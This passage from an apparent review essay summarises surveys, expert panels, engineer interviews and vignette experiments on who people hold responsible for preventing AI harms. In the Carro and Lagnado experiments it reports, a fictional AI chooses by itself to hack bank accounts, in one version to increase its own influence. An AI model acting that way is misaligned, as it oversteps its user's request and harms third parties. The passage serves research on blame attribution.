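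Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked about duties more directly in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*. They gave members of the public short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about harm that generative AI might do through the American media five years in the future. The stories covered ten problems, such as fake news, a lack of fact-checking, unemployment and addiction. Each participant read three stories and, after each one, wrote four pairs, each naming a person or organisation and the action it should take to prevent the harm.

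Barnett and colleagues merged similar suggestions into 228 pairs, with 16 to 31 for each problem. They rewrote each pair as a statement of what someone should do, such as that schools should promote healthy use of generative AI, and asked a different group of people how strongly they agreed and how urgent it was. This is closer to measuring preventive responsibility than a poll about who is "responsible", because each statement includes a task. A legislator who reads that 49% of people named government doesn't learn what they wanted government to do.

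However, giving people four empty boxes encourages them to name four parties, even if they would otherwise have thought of only one. Before the second survey, the researchers also removed ideas that could not become policy, including one that families and friends should intervene when someone is addicted to AI-generated content. This was sensible for a project meant to inform lawmakers, but the final list therefore understates what people expect of one another.

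### Support for particular safeguards

Polls about safeguards produce larger majorities than polls about who is responsible. The most favourable figures come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on its June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a Gallup survey, conducted after the one with Telescope, that asked who should test AI systems before release. In the UK, the research organisation NatCen asked about laws and regulators.

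| Safeguard | Support | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | US, Verasight |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | US, Verasight |
| Federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% | US, Verasight |
| Independent experts test systems before release | 72% | US, Vigers and Lall |
| Government tests systems before release | 48% | US, Vigers and Lall |
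| Each company tests systems before release | 37% | US, Vigers and Lall |
| Laws regulating the use of AI | 72% | UK, NatCen |
| Companies legally liable for damage | 64% | Britain, YouGov |
| Stricter government regulation of testing | 61% | Britain, YouGov |
| Independent audits before deployment | 42% | Britain, YouGov |
| Self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24% | Britain, YouGov |

Independent checks before release appear in the table three times, with 89%, 72% and 42% support. Americans and Britons may differ on this, but the question format probably matters more. People can agree to a proposal presented on its own without much thought. YouGov appears to have offered its safeguards as a list, so respondents had to divide their attention between audits and other options such as liability and regulation. The 42% therefore doesn't show that most Britons oppose audits. The ranking within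 one survey is better evidence than a comparison between surveys, and companies' own efforts rank last in both YouGov's and Gallup's results.

In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall, 97% of Americans thought that AI safety should be subject to rules. When asked who should write them, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% would let each company write its own. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer. Americans seem to object less to companies writing the rules together than to each company writing its own.

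Support for a safeguard is more informative when people have considered what they might give up for it. The Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy group, reports that 90% of Americans agree that AI companies should have a legal duty of loyalty to their users, but few people would object to loyalty in the abstract. Gallup gave Americans a harder choice, between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development, although 79% of the same sample thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

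Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives a narrower result from August 2026, with 59% supporting strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% supporting minimal regulation to promote innovation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes six choices between safety and economic opportunity, including one about independent oversight. More people chose safety in all six. So the majorities remain when questions mention some downside, though they may shrink. But slower progress is a remote drawback for most people, and someone who would happily accept it might be less patient with a chatbot that keeps refusing harmless requests.

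Evidence from other countries is thinner. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a global survey from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, in which 71% rejected the statement that AI regulation is not needed. As regulators of AI, 67% accepted government and existing regulators, 67% an independent AI regulator and 64% industry. Regulation by government and industry together was the most widely accepted option, at 70%. Respondents were less hostile to industry than Britons were in 2026, but they judged each arrangement separately, and few of them can have used a modern chatbot.

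### Whom people trust to do it

People often want a party to prevent harm from AI but don't trust it to do so. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) found this before most people had heard of generative AI. Its 2,000 American respondents thought all 13 listed problems were important for technology companies and governments to manage, but had only low to moderate trust in either to manage them.

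Trust has not improved much since. According to the Pew Research Center, 67% of American adults in February 2026 had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Dreksler and colleagues cite British polls from 2023 in which only 18% were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

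Some of this distrust depends on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% in Pew's surveys, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A poll on whether government should be in charge of AI safety may therefore partly measure what people think of the current president.

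Distrust of both companies and governments would explain why independent experts do so well in Gallup's survey, and partnerships in RAND's. It would also explain why 58% of Britons surveyed by NatCen said an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. But NatCen found that adults under 45 leaned towards oversight led by companies. Young people in other countries may not share that preference. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

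### What people expect of users

The 11.6% of Li and colleagues' participants who mentioned users mostly wanted them to check what a chatbot tells them and to avoid relying on it too much. Some feared that people who don't check will spread false information, and others that people will lose the habit of thinking for themselves. One participant wrote that it was "really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has". Another precaution is not to use AI when a mistake would be serious. One person who read the nut-allergy scenario had asked AI for recipes before but would not for this friend, because "It could be life and death."

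When Gallup asked Americans in 2024 how much personal accountability they should take for using AI responsibly, 55% said "a lot" and 32% said "some". Both shares are far higher than 11.6%, but accepting a duty that a pollster has just described is easier than thinking of one. Using AI responsibly can also mean not cheating or deceiving anyone with it, so these answers cover misuse as well as checking for errors. People who used more AI products felt no more accountable than others. Among younger adults, 23% said they should take very little accountability or none, more than twice the share among people aged 40 and over.

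Many people do not know when they are using AI. Only 36% of Gallup's respondents said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common kinds of product that contain it, such as navigation apps and streaming services. People can hardly take special care with a technology they have not noticed. One in seven Britons fears that an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, according to TechRadar's *'You could be responsible for what your AI does'*.

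Several of Li and colleagues' participants said that users would need help to do their part. One wanted every AI user to receive a disclosure of the harms AI could cause. Others wanted schools to teach people about these tools, including how the tools might affect their thinking. Li and colleagues agree, and also want developers to design features that make it easier to check whether an answer is true. They warn against giving users responsibility without power. Lessons and disclosures won't help someone who, like the letting agency's clerk, may have nothing to check an answer against.

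Affected third parties, such as the applicant, need a different kind of help. Of the Americans surveyed by Rutgers, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and the same share said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers. In NatCen's survey, 65% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could find out how it made them.

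## What developers and other specialists say

Specialists in AI risk, like the public, expect AI companies and governments to do the most to prevent harm. Yet many people who build AI systems don't see preventing harm as part of their jobs. They usually feel responsible for their own piece of the software and expect managers, clients, lawmakers or users to deal with the rest.

### A panel of 272 specialists

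Saeri and colleagues questioned their specialists in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

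The panel considered 24 risks, including false information, discrimination, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they scored seven parties from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The parties were developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, deployers, suppliers of computing power or data, governance bodies, users, and affected third parties. Governance bodies included governments, regulators and the organisations that write technical standards.

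Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all risks, and governance bodies received 4 or 5 on most. Affected third parties scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel considered them and users the most vulnerable, with median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all risks. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as moderate at most when they report the scores but as moderate to high for many risks in their discussion.

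The panel scored each party separately, so a high score for developers did not lower the score for governments. The medians therefore show that specialists expect a lot from both, but not how the two should divide any particular task.

The participants' comments explain some of the scores. One participant held developers primarily responsible because they choose a model's design and default settings. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for the false stories they share but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues add that a single model can contribute to many kinds of harm, so improving it may reduce several risks. For the most severe harms, they think deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale.

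One reason governance bodies scored highly is that the panel doubted companies would act on their own. A developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to others. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two most responsible parties could both fail, because competition also gives companies a reason to press governments for weaker rules. One participant thought companies that lobby against regulation should be considered far more responsible.

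Some participants did not want to excuse users. One objected that most toxic content comes from people who prod a chatbot to produce it. Another, writing about discrimination, compared developers to knife makers, who would sell blunt knives if they were held responsible for every stabbing. A third put the main responsibility for unreliable systems on the deployer, who decides whether a system suits the task, but also wanted developers to tell deployers clearly what their models cannot do. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle most of these disagreements, because they are about how much weight to give distant causes compared with nearby ones.

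The panel consisted mainly of researchers. The study lists an employer type for 227 participants, of whom 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Some participants had volunteered through a public form, and they may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do.

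The scores also combine obligation, capability and causal influence, so a score of 5 does not show which of the three a participant had in mind. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work. A legislator could cite the study as evidence that researchers want developers to do more, but would need other evidence to decide what to require of them.

### How engineers describe their own part

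Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, which publish their code for others to use and change. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was a job for somebody outside their own team.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, or dividing software into self-contained parts. An engineer can work on one part without knowing the details of the others, which makes large programs much easier to build. But engineers used to ignoring how other people's code works may also ignore how their own code is used. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the result as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control.

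Participants' answers depended on how far they were from the product's eventual users. A university researcher had found a general way to improve models' accuracy. He could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

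An engineer closer to the final product had built a demonstration of machine translation from ready-made components. He did not take full responsibility for the components, and he expected the next engineer to know that translations can be biased. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to defence firms worked even closer to the final product. His company vetted its customers, but he was still glad to have programme managers between his engineers and the users.

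Participants often lacked the time, knowledge or authority to do more. One said that nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI and that he had no time for it in his working week. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know what an X-ray machine looked like, so he would have had trouble judging the flaws in his images. At one company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute. Other teams gave such paperwork to contractors.

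Commercial pressure also worked against caution. One participant feared that discussing ethics with every customer would create a bottleneck when their company was already losing customers. Saeri and colleagues' panel worried about the same pressure.

Some participants did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. A client asked another team to track garment workers' movements. An engineer watched the client's videos, which showed people working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and worried that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest. The delay probably spared those workers from being tracked, but it depended on one person having watched the videos, and the client could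 still have hired another firm.

Widder and Nafus took the translation engineer's remarks as statements of fact, not attempts to escape blame, and they do not portray the engineers as cynical. He may have been right that the client could check the translations better than he could, but he had no way of knowing whether the client would.

Earlier interviews produced similar results. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury, which would leave out the tenant who loses a flat because of an invented debt. One developer who worked on health care, however, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. In *This is Just a Prototype*, developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but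 these did not affect how they worked.

These studies are small, and Widder and Nafus published their findings two months before the release of ChatGPT. They also focused mainly on engineers who work at a distance from the final user. Engineers at a company that trains a model and offers it to the public as its own chatbot might find it harder to say that the next firm in the chain will deal with a problem.

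### Lawmakers, clients and users

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, divided equally among universities, the public sector and private companies. They asked about ethics without defining it, so the answers cover more than preventing accidents. Participants typically said that more powerful people set the goals, that practitioners turned those goals into a working system, and that users and the system itself determined what happened next.

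The law was the most basic limit. One participant said that an organisation using data first asks whether its plans are legal, and that the ethical question is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another thought legal rules help well-meaning executives by letting them adopt a moral principle without having to defend it to shareholders. This is a good argument for regulating even companies that want to behave well, because a careful manager needs an answer when a colleague points out that a rival is moving faster.

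Participants also relied on their employers and clients. One was confident that the company was highly ethical and that its motto guided its work, but couldn't remember what the motto stood for. Another would advise clients and refuse to do anything illegal, but said that "ultimately, it's up to the client". A third complained that senior executives tell data scientists to maximise profits or clicks and give them no moral guidance. The company's advertisements may then end up on a neo-Nazi site because its visitors click on them so often. Nobody in the company wants that result, but it follows from the goal the executives chose and the system the data scientists built to achieve it.

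Practitioners kept the technical part of the responsibility for themselves. Clients rarely understand the algorithms, so practitioners make many decisions that no one else reviews. One admitted to making trade-offs naively, based on the team's own experience, without understanding what they would mean for other people. Another described having only an afternoon for an improvement and not wanting to spend a week on it. An engineer at the software firm that built the tenant-screening assistant might make a similar choice about how it handles a badly scanned page, and so affect how often it reports a debt that doesn't exist. The letting agency might never learn that there was a choice.

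Participants assigned much of the responsibility for a system after its release to users and machines. One compared AI developers to a gun maker whose customer in the army shoots somebody. Another imagined defending a medical system that had made a fatal mistake by saying that the team had done a safety analysis and missed the fault only because the system was so complicated, and that "sometimes accidents happen". This defence is close to Matthias's responsibility gap. Orr and Davis start from the opposite assumption, that people remain responsible for technology even when it has powerful effects of its own. They found that practitioners worried about unintended effects while giving up responsibility for them.

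The comparisons with guns, pipes and knives all concern a customer who uses a product deliberately. They are reasonable, if debatable, arguments about misuse, but they don't fit unintended behaviour. When the assistant invents a debt, the clerk hasn't used it to target anyone. The case is more like Matthias's exploding candle, for which he held the manufacturer responsible. Even if engineers are right that criminals are to blame for their crimes, that doesn't explain who should stop a product from failing in ordinary use.

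Colleagues at the same company can also disagree. In 2020 and 2021, researchers interviewed 63 employees of a large, unnamed multinational technology company. Some thought everyone shared responsibility for AI, while others thought each team was responsible for its own part. Many wanted a specific person or group to be responsible, but they disagreed about whether it should be the engineers, the manager who owned the product, the people who put it to use, or the chief executive. One wanted the company to prove that it had taken care, and an outside body to check the proof.

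Several of these employees imagined responsibility as a chain in which each person knows who handled the system before them. In practice, people changed teams or left, and some products no longer had an owner. This can happen without anyone evading a duty. For example, if an engineer knows that a model fails on handwritten documents but leaves without writing it down, the next team may use it on such documents in good faith.

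*No One to Blame* (2026) finds this problem of many hands both within organisations and between them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* attributes the problem partly to poor record-keeping along the supply chain. Better records would make it harder for each firm to blame the next, though they would not settle who should have prevented a harm.

### Medical tools and wider surveys

One might expect people who build medical software to feel more responsible, since their mistakes can injure patients. Their views matter particularly because oversight of these tools appears to be moving towards methods that rely heavily on self-regulation, according to *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023). Self-regulation can work only if developers recognise what they are supposed to regulate.

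In the United States, researchers interviewed 40 developers of machine-learning tools that make predictions for health care. The developers' views of their own responsibility varied widely. Seven in ten expressed some moral engagement, but in most cases this was only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer accepted responsibility, dealt with a conflict of interest or identified something they could do. The researchers also found eight ways developers played down possible harms or shifted responsibility elsewhere. They concluded that rules that depend on developers' sense of duty may have limited success unless developers also receive education and guidance on their duties.

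Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) report more favourable findings in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. In August and September 2024, they surveyed 414 people in 43 countries who worked in or around software, 307 of whom had experience of developing AI. Of those 307, 88% were at least somewhat familiar with accountability and responsibility as a principle of AI ethics, and 68% said they often or always considered such principles in their work.

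These answers are consistent with the interviews, because an engineer can think about ethics every day, for example when deciding how to protect personal data, and still believe that the client must check the system's output. People may also tell researchers that they think about ethics more often than they do. Baldwin and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and online forums, so the sample may not be typical of the industry.

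The survey is more useful for showing how teams divide the work. Managers knew the most about the principles and often set ethical guidelines and led risk assessments. People in development roles checked a model's outputs and tested whether it worked equally well for different groups. Security and privacy staff concentrated on measures such as encryption and access control. This division is sensible if somebody also looks for problems that no role covers. Baldwin and colleagues cite earlier work by Pant and colleagues, who found that unclear boundaries between roles often shift accountability to users or senior management.

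Employees of companies with fewer than six people or more than a hundred were the least familiar with the principles. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that very small firms lack the resources for this work, while larger ones may leave it to policy teams. If so, an engineer at a large company could know little about its safeguards even if the company has not neglected them, and interviews with engineers alone would be a poor guide to what the company does.

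About two-thirds of participants expected regulation to have at least a somewhat positive effect on technology in their field, while about 10% expected a negative one. Those who worried about regulation mentioned slower innovation and compliance costs, while others thought rules would increase customers' trust. The views of people who build AI are close to those of Saeri and colleagues' panel on regulation, even if the two groups disagree about developers' own role.

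### The company and the engineer

Much of the apparent conflict between the panel and the engineers arises because they use "developer" to mean different things. Saeri and colleagues told their participants that a general-purpose developer was an "entity that creates general-purpose foundation models", so the panel's scores of 4 and 5 apply to organisations, not to the individual engineers who clean data or write tests. The engineers in the interviews were speaking about themselves.

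The two groups also had different firms in mind. The panel gave its highest scores to companies that train general-purpose models, whereas many people who call themselves AI developers work with models that others have trained. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 43% of those with development experience used services that let outside software send requests to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer at the software firm in the tenant-screening example can test the assistant and change its instructions, but cannot retrain the underlying model or inspect the data it was trained on.

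Even within one company, the employer has powers that its engineers lack. It decides when to release a model, how many testers to hire, which customers to accept and whether a bad test result will delay a launch. An organisation that controls the budget and timetable can feasibly meet a duty to test thoroughly, but placing the same duty on an engineer who has one afternoon would fail Porter and colleagues' standard for a fair duty.

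An AI company can have a duty to reduce invented facts even if each of its engineers truthfully says that this is not their job. But if all of them say so, the company is not doing its duty, because it can act only through people. At least one of them needs the task, the time to do it and the authority to delay a release. Not having been told to do it may be a fair excuse for a junior engineer, but it is a poor one for the executives who decide what people are told to do. This is why Thompson wanted organisations to name their overseers before anything goes wrong.

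Engineers still have some duties, because they sometimes know things their managers don't. The engineer who watched the garment workers' videos understood what the project would mean for the workers, and the Australian practitioners made technical choices that their clients couldn't evaluate. It is reasonable to expect engineers and practitioners like these to report dangers they notice, record known faults for whoever takes over, and refuse to hide bad results, but not to foresee every use of a general-purpose tool.

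Whether engineers report a danger also depends on their employer. One employee at the anonymous multinational said that engineers often become scapegoats because they do the work. If admitting a fault leads to punishment, people will keep faults to themselves and the company will lose its best source of warnings. The engineer may then be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a release date that somebody else chose. Most Britons in YouGov's poll blamed the AI company and not its individual engineers, so they seem to distinguish between the two.

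Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to connect what engineers know with what organisations can do. In the most modest, engineers would still concentrate on their own parts of a system. A manager would decide which questions belong to engineers and which to sales, legal or design staff. Each group would add what it knows to a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits, and companies would pass the card along with the model. Engineers would no longer have to answer questions outside their knowledge. But the people a system might harm would not help write the card, and it could still omit dangers that nobody had been asked about.

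The second approach would strengthen the links between companies through contracts and tougher questions from customers. The letting agency could ask how often the assistant invents a debt before buying it, and the software firm could ask the same of the company that trained the model. Managers would then have a commercial reason to pay for an engineer's tests. The approach would work less well for a small customer that has little bargaining power or doesn't know what to ask.

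The third approach would develop each system with the people it will affect, rather than build separate parts for unknown users. Widder and Nafus describe a North Carolina project in which researchers met community health workers every week for 19 months, and then every two weeks for another six, to create a patient intake form. This is feasible for a form with a known purpose, but a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot meet everyone who will use it, let alone everyone whose references those users will ask it to summarise.

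## Experiments on how people divide blame

Psychologists use vignette experiments to study which facts of a case change people's minds about who is responsible, something surveys and interviews rarely show. They write several versions of a short story, or vignette, that ideally differ in one detail, give each participant one version at random, and ask who was to blame. If readers of one version blame the user more, the detail is probably the reason, because random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects.

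In many of these experiments participants can also blame the AI system itself, which has no money and cannot be a defendant in court.

### When the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, based five experiments on one story. After an exchange with a user called Henry Brown, a popular AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. They rated each party separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

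In the first experiment, 50 people read that Henry had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack the accounts. On average, they rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause of the loss and Henry at 42.2. For blame, they rated the AI at 78.4 and Henry at 45. When explaining their ratings, participants most often mentioned intentions and foresight (26% of responses), the AI's autonomy (20%) and rule-breaking (18%).

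The AI was also the last to act before the money disappeared, and people often treat the latest action as the main cause. The second experiment, with about 160 people, therefore varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry asked only for money, the causal ratings were 51 for Henry and 80 for the AI. When he explicitly told it to hack the bank, they were 82 for Henry and 62 for the AI, even though the AI still carried out the theft.

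Some participants read a version in which Henry had not asked for anything. He had mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the AI hacked the accounts because it inferred that money would increase its own influence. Participants gave almost the same ratings as when he had asked for money, and Henry still scored 49 for blame, though it is hard to see what he had done wrong. Some people may choose the middle of a scale for anyone in the story, so the differences between versions are more informative than any single score.

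Carro and Lagnado think the AI's autonomy explains the reversal, but Henry's conduct changed too. When he ordered the hacking he was committing a crime, and participants read that he was "a malicious user". The experiment therefore compares misuse with unintended behaviour as much as a tool with an autonomous agent. Participants mostly blamed the user for misuse and the AI for unintended behaviour, but the experiment can't show how much of this shift was due to autonomy alone.

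The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Henry scored 94 for blame when he chose the crime himself and about 87 when he obeyed the AI's order to hack the bank. The AI scored 74 when it chose the crime itself and 47 when it obeyed Henry's order. Participants seem to have accepted obedience as a partial excuse for a machine but not for a person, possibly because a person is free to refuse. But AI systems can also refuse criminal requests if their developers train them to, and the story had not yet mentioned a developer.

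### Adding a careless developer

The fourth experiment added details to the story. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer had released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and Henry had gone grocery shopping while it was running. The table gives the average blame scores from the second and fourth experiments.

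| What participants read | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| User asks for nothing, AI chooses goal and method | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

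Participants blamed the careless developer heavily in both versions, although it was furthest from the theft. Including the developer did not significantly change the ratings of the AI. It lowered blame on Henry from 50 to 36 when he had asked only for money, even though the story also gave participants a new reason to criticise him, the shopping trip. It made no real difference to his blame when he had ordered the crime.

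This comparison is weaker than it looks because participants were not randomly assigned to learn of a developer. The scores without one came from the earlier experiment, whose participants were younger, with an average age of about 38 compared with 46. The drop in blame was also only just statistically significant. The developer was careless in both versions, so finding out whether thorough testing would protect a company from blame would require a version in which the developer tests thoroughly and the AI hacks the bank anyway.

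The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out, and did not mention a developer. When Henry asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame score of 79, the model 70 and Henry 28. Henry had scored 50 in the second experiment, where he behaved the same way. Participants could have given everyone a high score, so they did not have to lower his in order to blame the others. They may have reasoned as if blame were a fixed quantity, the habit that makes the problem of many hands seem worse than it is. If real observers do the same, a company's lawyer could reduce the blame on one party by describing more of the others.

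Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since participants held people responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. The results show that the public readily finds someone to blame. But Matthias's argument was about whether such blame is fair, and we can't tell that from a high score for the developer. He might also accept blaming the developer in this case, because a developer that skips its tests has neglected something it could control.

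### When a person checks the AI's work

Many organisations use AI to draft decisions that an employee then approves. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a legal decision involving an AI and a human reviewer. All participants read that the decision had given too little weight to mitigating information and that the outcome was inappropriate. One group read that the AI had only searched for and organised documents. Another read that it had written a recommendation, which the reviewer could check against the evidence, revise or reject. The third group read that the AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly looked for obvious procedural errors.

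| The AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's responsibility fell most when the AI began writing recommendations, although the reviewer could still reject them. An employer might take this as a warning that giving a reviewer the right to overrule the machine does not make people see the decision as the reviewer's own. However, the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to step in all changed together, so Liu and Li cannot say which of these mattered. They also cannot establish why 18 of the 318 people they recruited are missing from the results, or whether those 18 had already read a story.

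Participants assigned the reviewer less of the responsibility as the AI did more of the work, which seems to conflict with the idea of a moral crumple zone. But they had read exactly what the reviewer could and could not do. Elish expects the nearest operator to take the blame in the days after an accident, when newspaper readers usually don't have that information.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments on self-driving cars with conflicting results. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. A year later, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. A company could therefore be wrong to expect the public always to blame the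 person, or always the machine.

### Giving the AI a name and a personality

Chatbots often have names and talk about themselves as people do. If this makes a system seem to have a mind, people may blame it and place less blame on the company behind it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this idea in three studies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories drawn from real incidents. In one, a photo service labelled pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an algorithm put high-status people ahead of others for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, which did not include users. On average, they assigned 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI.

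The programmer's large share contrasts with YouGov's poll, in which far more Britons chose the AI company than its researchers or engineers. But YouGov's respondents could choose only one party, while Joo's participants could divide responsibility and gave three-quarters of it to the programmer and the employer combined. The shares also depend on which parties are listed. When Joo later added a team that managed the AI to a story about violent children's videos, the team received about 30% and the programmer about 24%.

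Participants also rated how capable each AI was of planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions. Most saw little sign of a mind. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with assigning about four percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI and three fewer to the company. This was only a correlation, so Joo then varied the description of the AI.

In the second study, some participants read about a nameless program and others about one named "Tay", described as a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Those who read about Tay found the AI more at fault, averaging 3.03 out of 7 compared with 2.36. They did not find the company less at fault. Its average was slightly higher, at 6.04 compared with 5.63, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In this study, participants rated each party separately.

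In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame, this time for videos that had shown a three-year-old a gruesome death. When the AI was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist, its share was 10.2% instead of 5.8%, and the company's was 23.2% instead of 29.5%. Joo tested these differences only in the predicted direction, and neither would have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction. Participants also read that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. Believing that the AI had these abilities is a better reason to blame it than its personality or hobby.

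Participants assigned the company less blame only when they had to take any extra blame for the AI from somebody else. Joo accepts that the result depends on how one measures blame and calls for caution. The finding still matters when people have to divide a fixed total, as courts often must when they split the cost of a harm.

The small share for Joo's AI systems seems hard to reconcile with the score of 80 in the first bank experiment, but the two studies asked different questions, which partly explains the gap. If an AI scores 80 out of 100 for causing a loss, others can score just as high, whereas a larger percentage share for one party means a smaller share for another. The stories also differed, as the bank story stressed that the AI had made its own decision, while Joo's photo service had only mislabelled pictures. People in 2026 may also find it easier to imagine an AI that acts for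 itself. These studies cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Everyday human-like wording about AI seems to affect blame less than giving the AI a name and hobbies. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or systems that recommend products and videos. Half read human-like wording, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

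The wording made little or no difference to these rankings. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and they found such evidence for all three parties across both kinds of technology. After another 97 people read articles about the severe dangers of AI, they became more pessimistic about its effect on society and about safety testing, but the evidence still favoured little or no change in how they ranked users and developers.

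These results are compatible with Joo's, because a shift of four percentage points would not show up in a ranking if the order stayed the same. Hou and colleagues also varied the language of general articles and then asked about unrelated incidents, whereas Joo gave a personality to the system that had done the harm. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might have a larger effect than a single reading session. But reading one newspaper article in which a chatbot "thinks" probably does not persuade many people to excuse its developer.

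### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

If people blame an AI system, someone else may have to pay its share. To study who that would be, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, judge an imaginary case as mock jurors. The participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it acted carelessly, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

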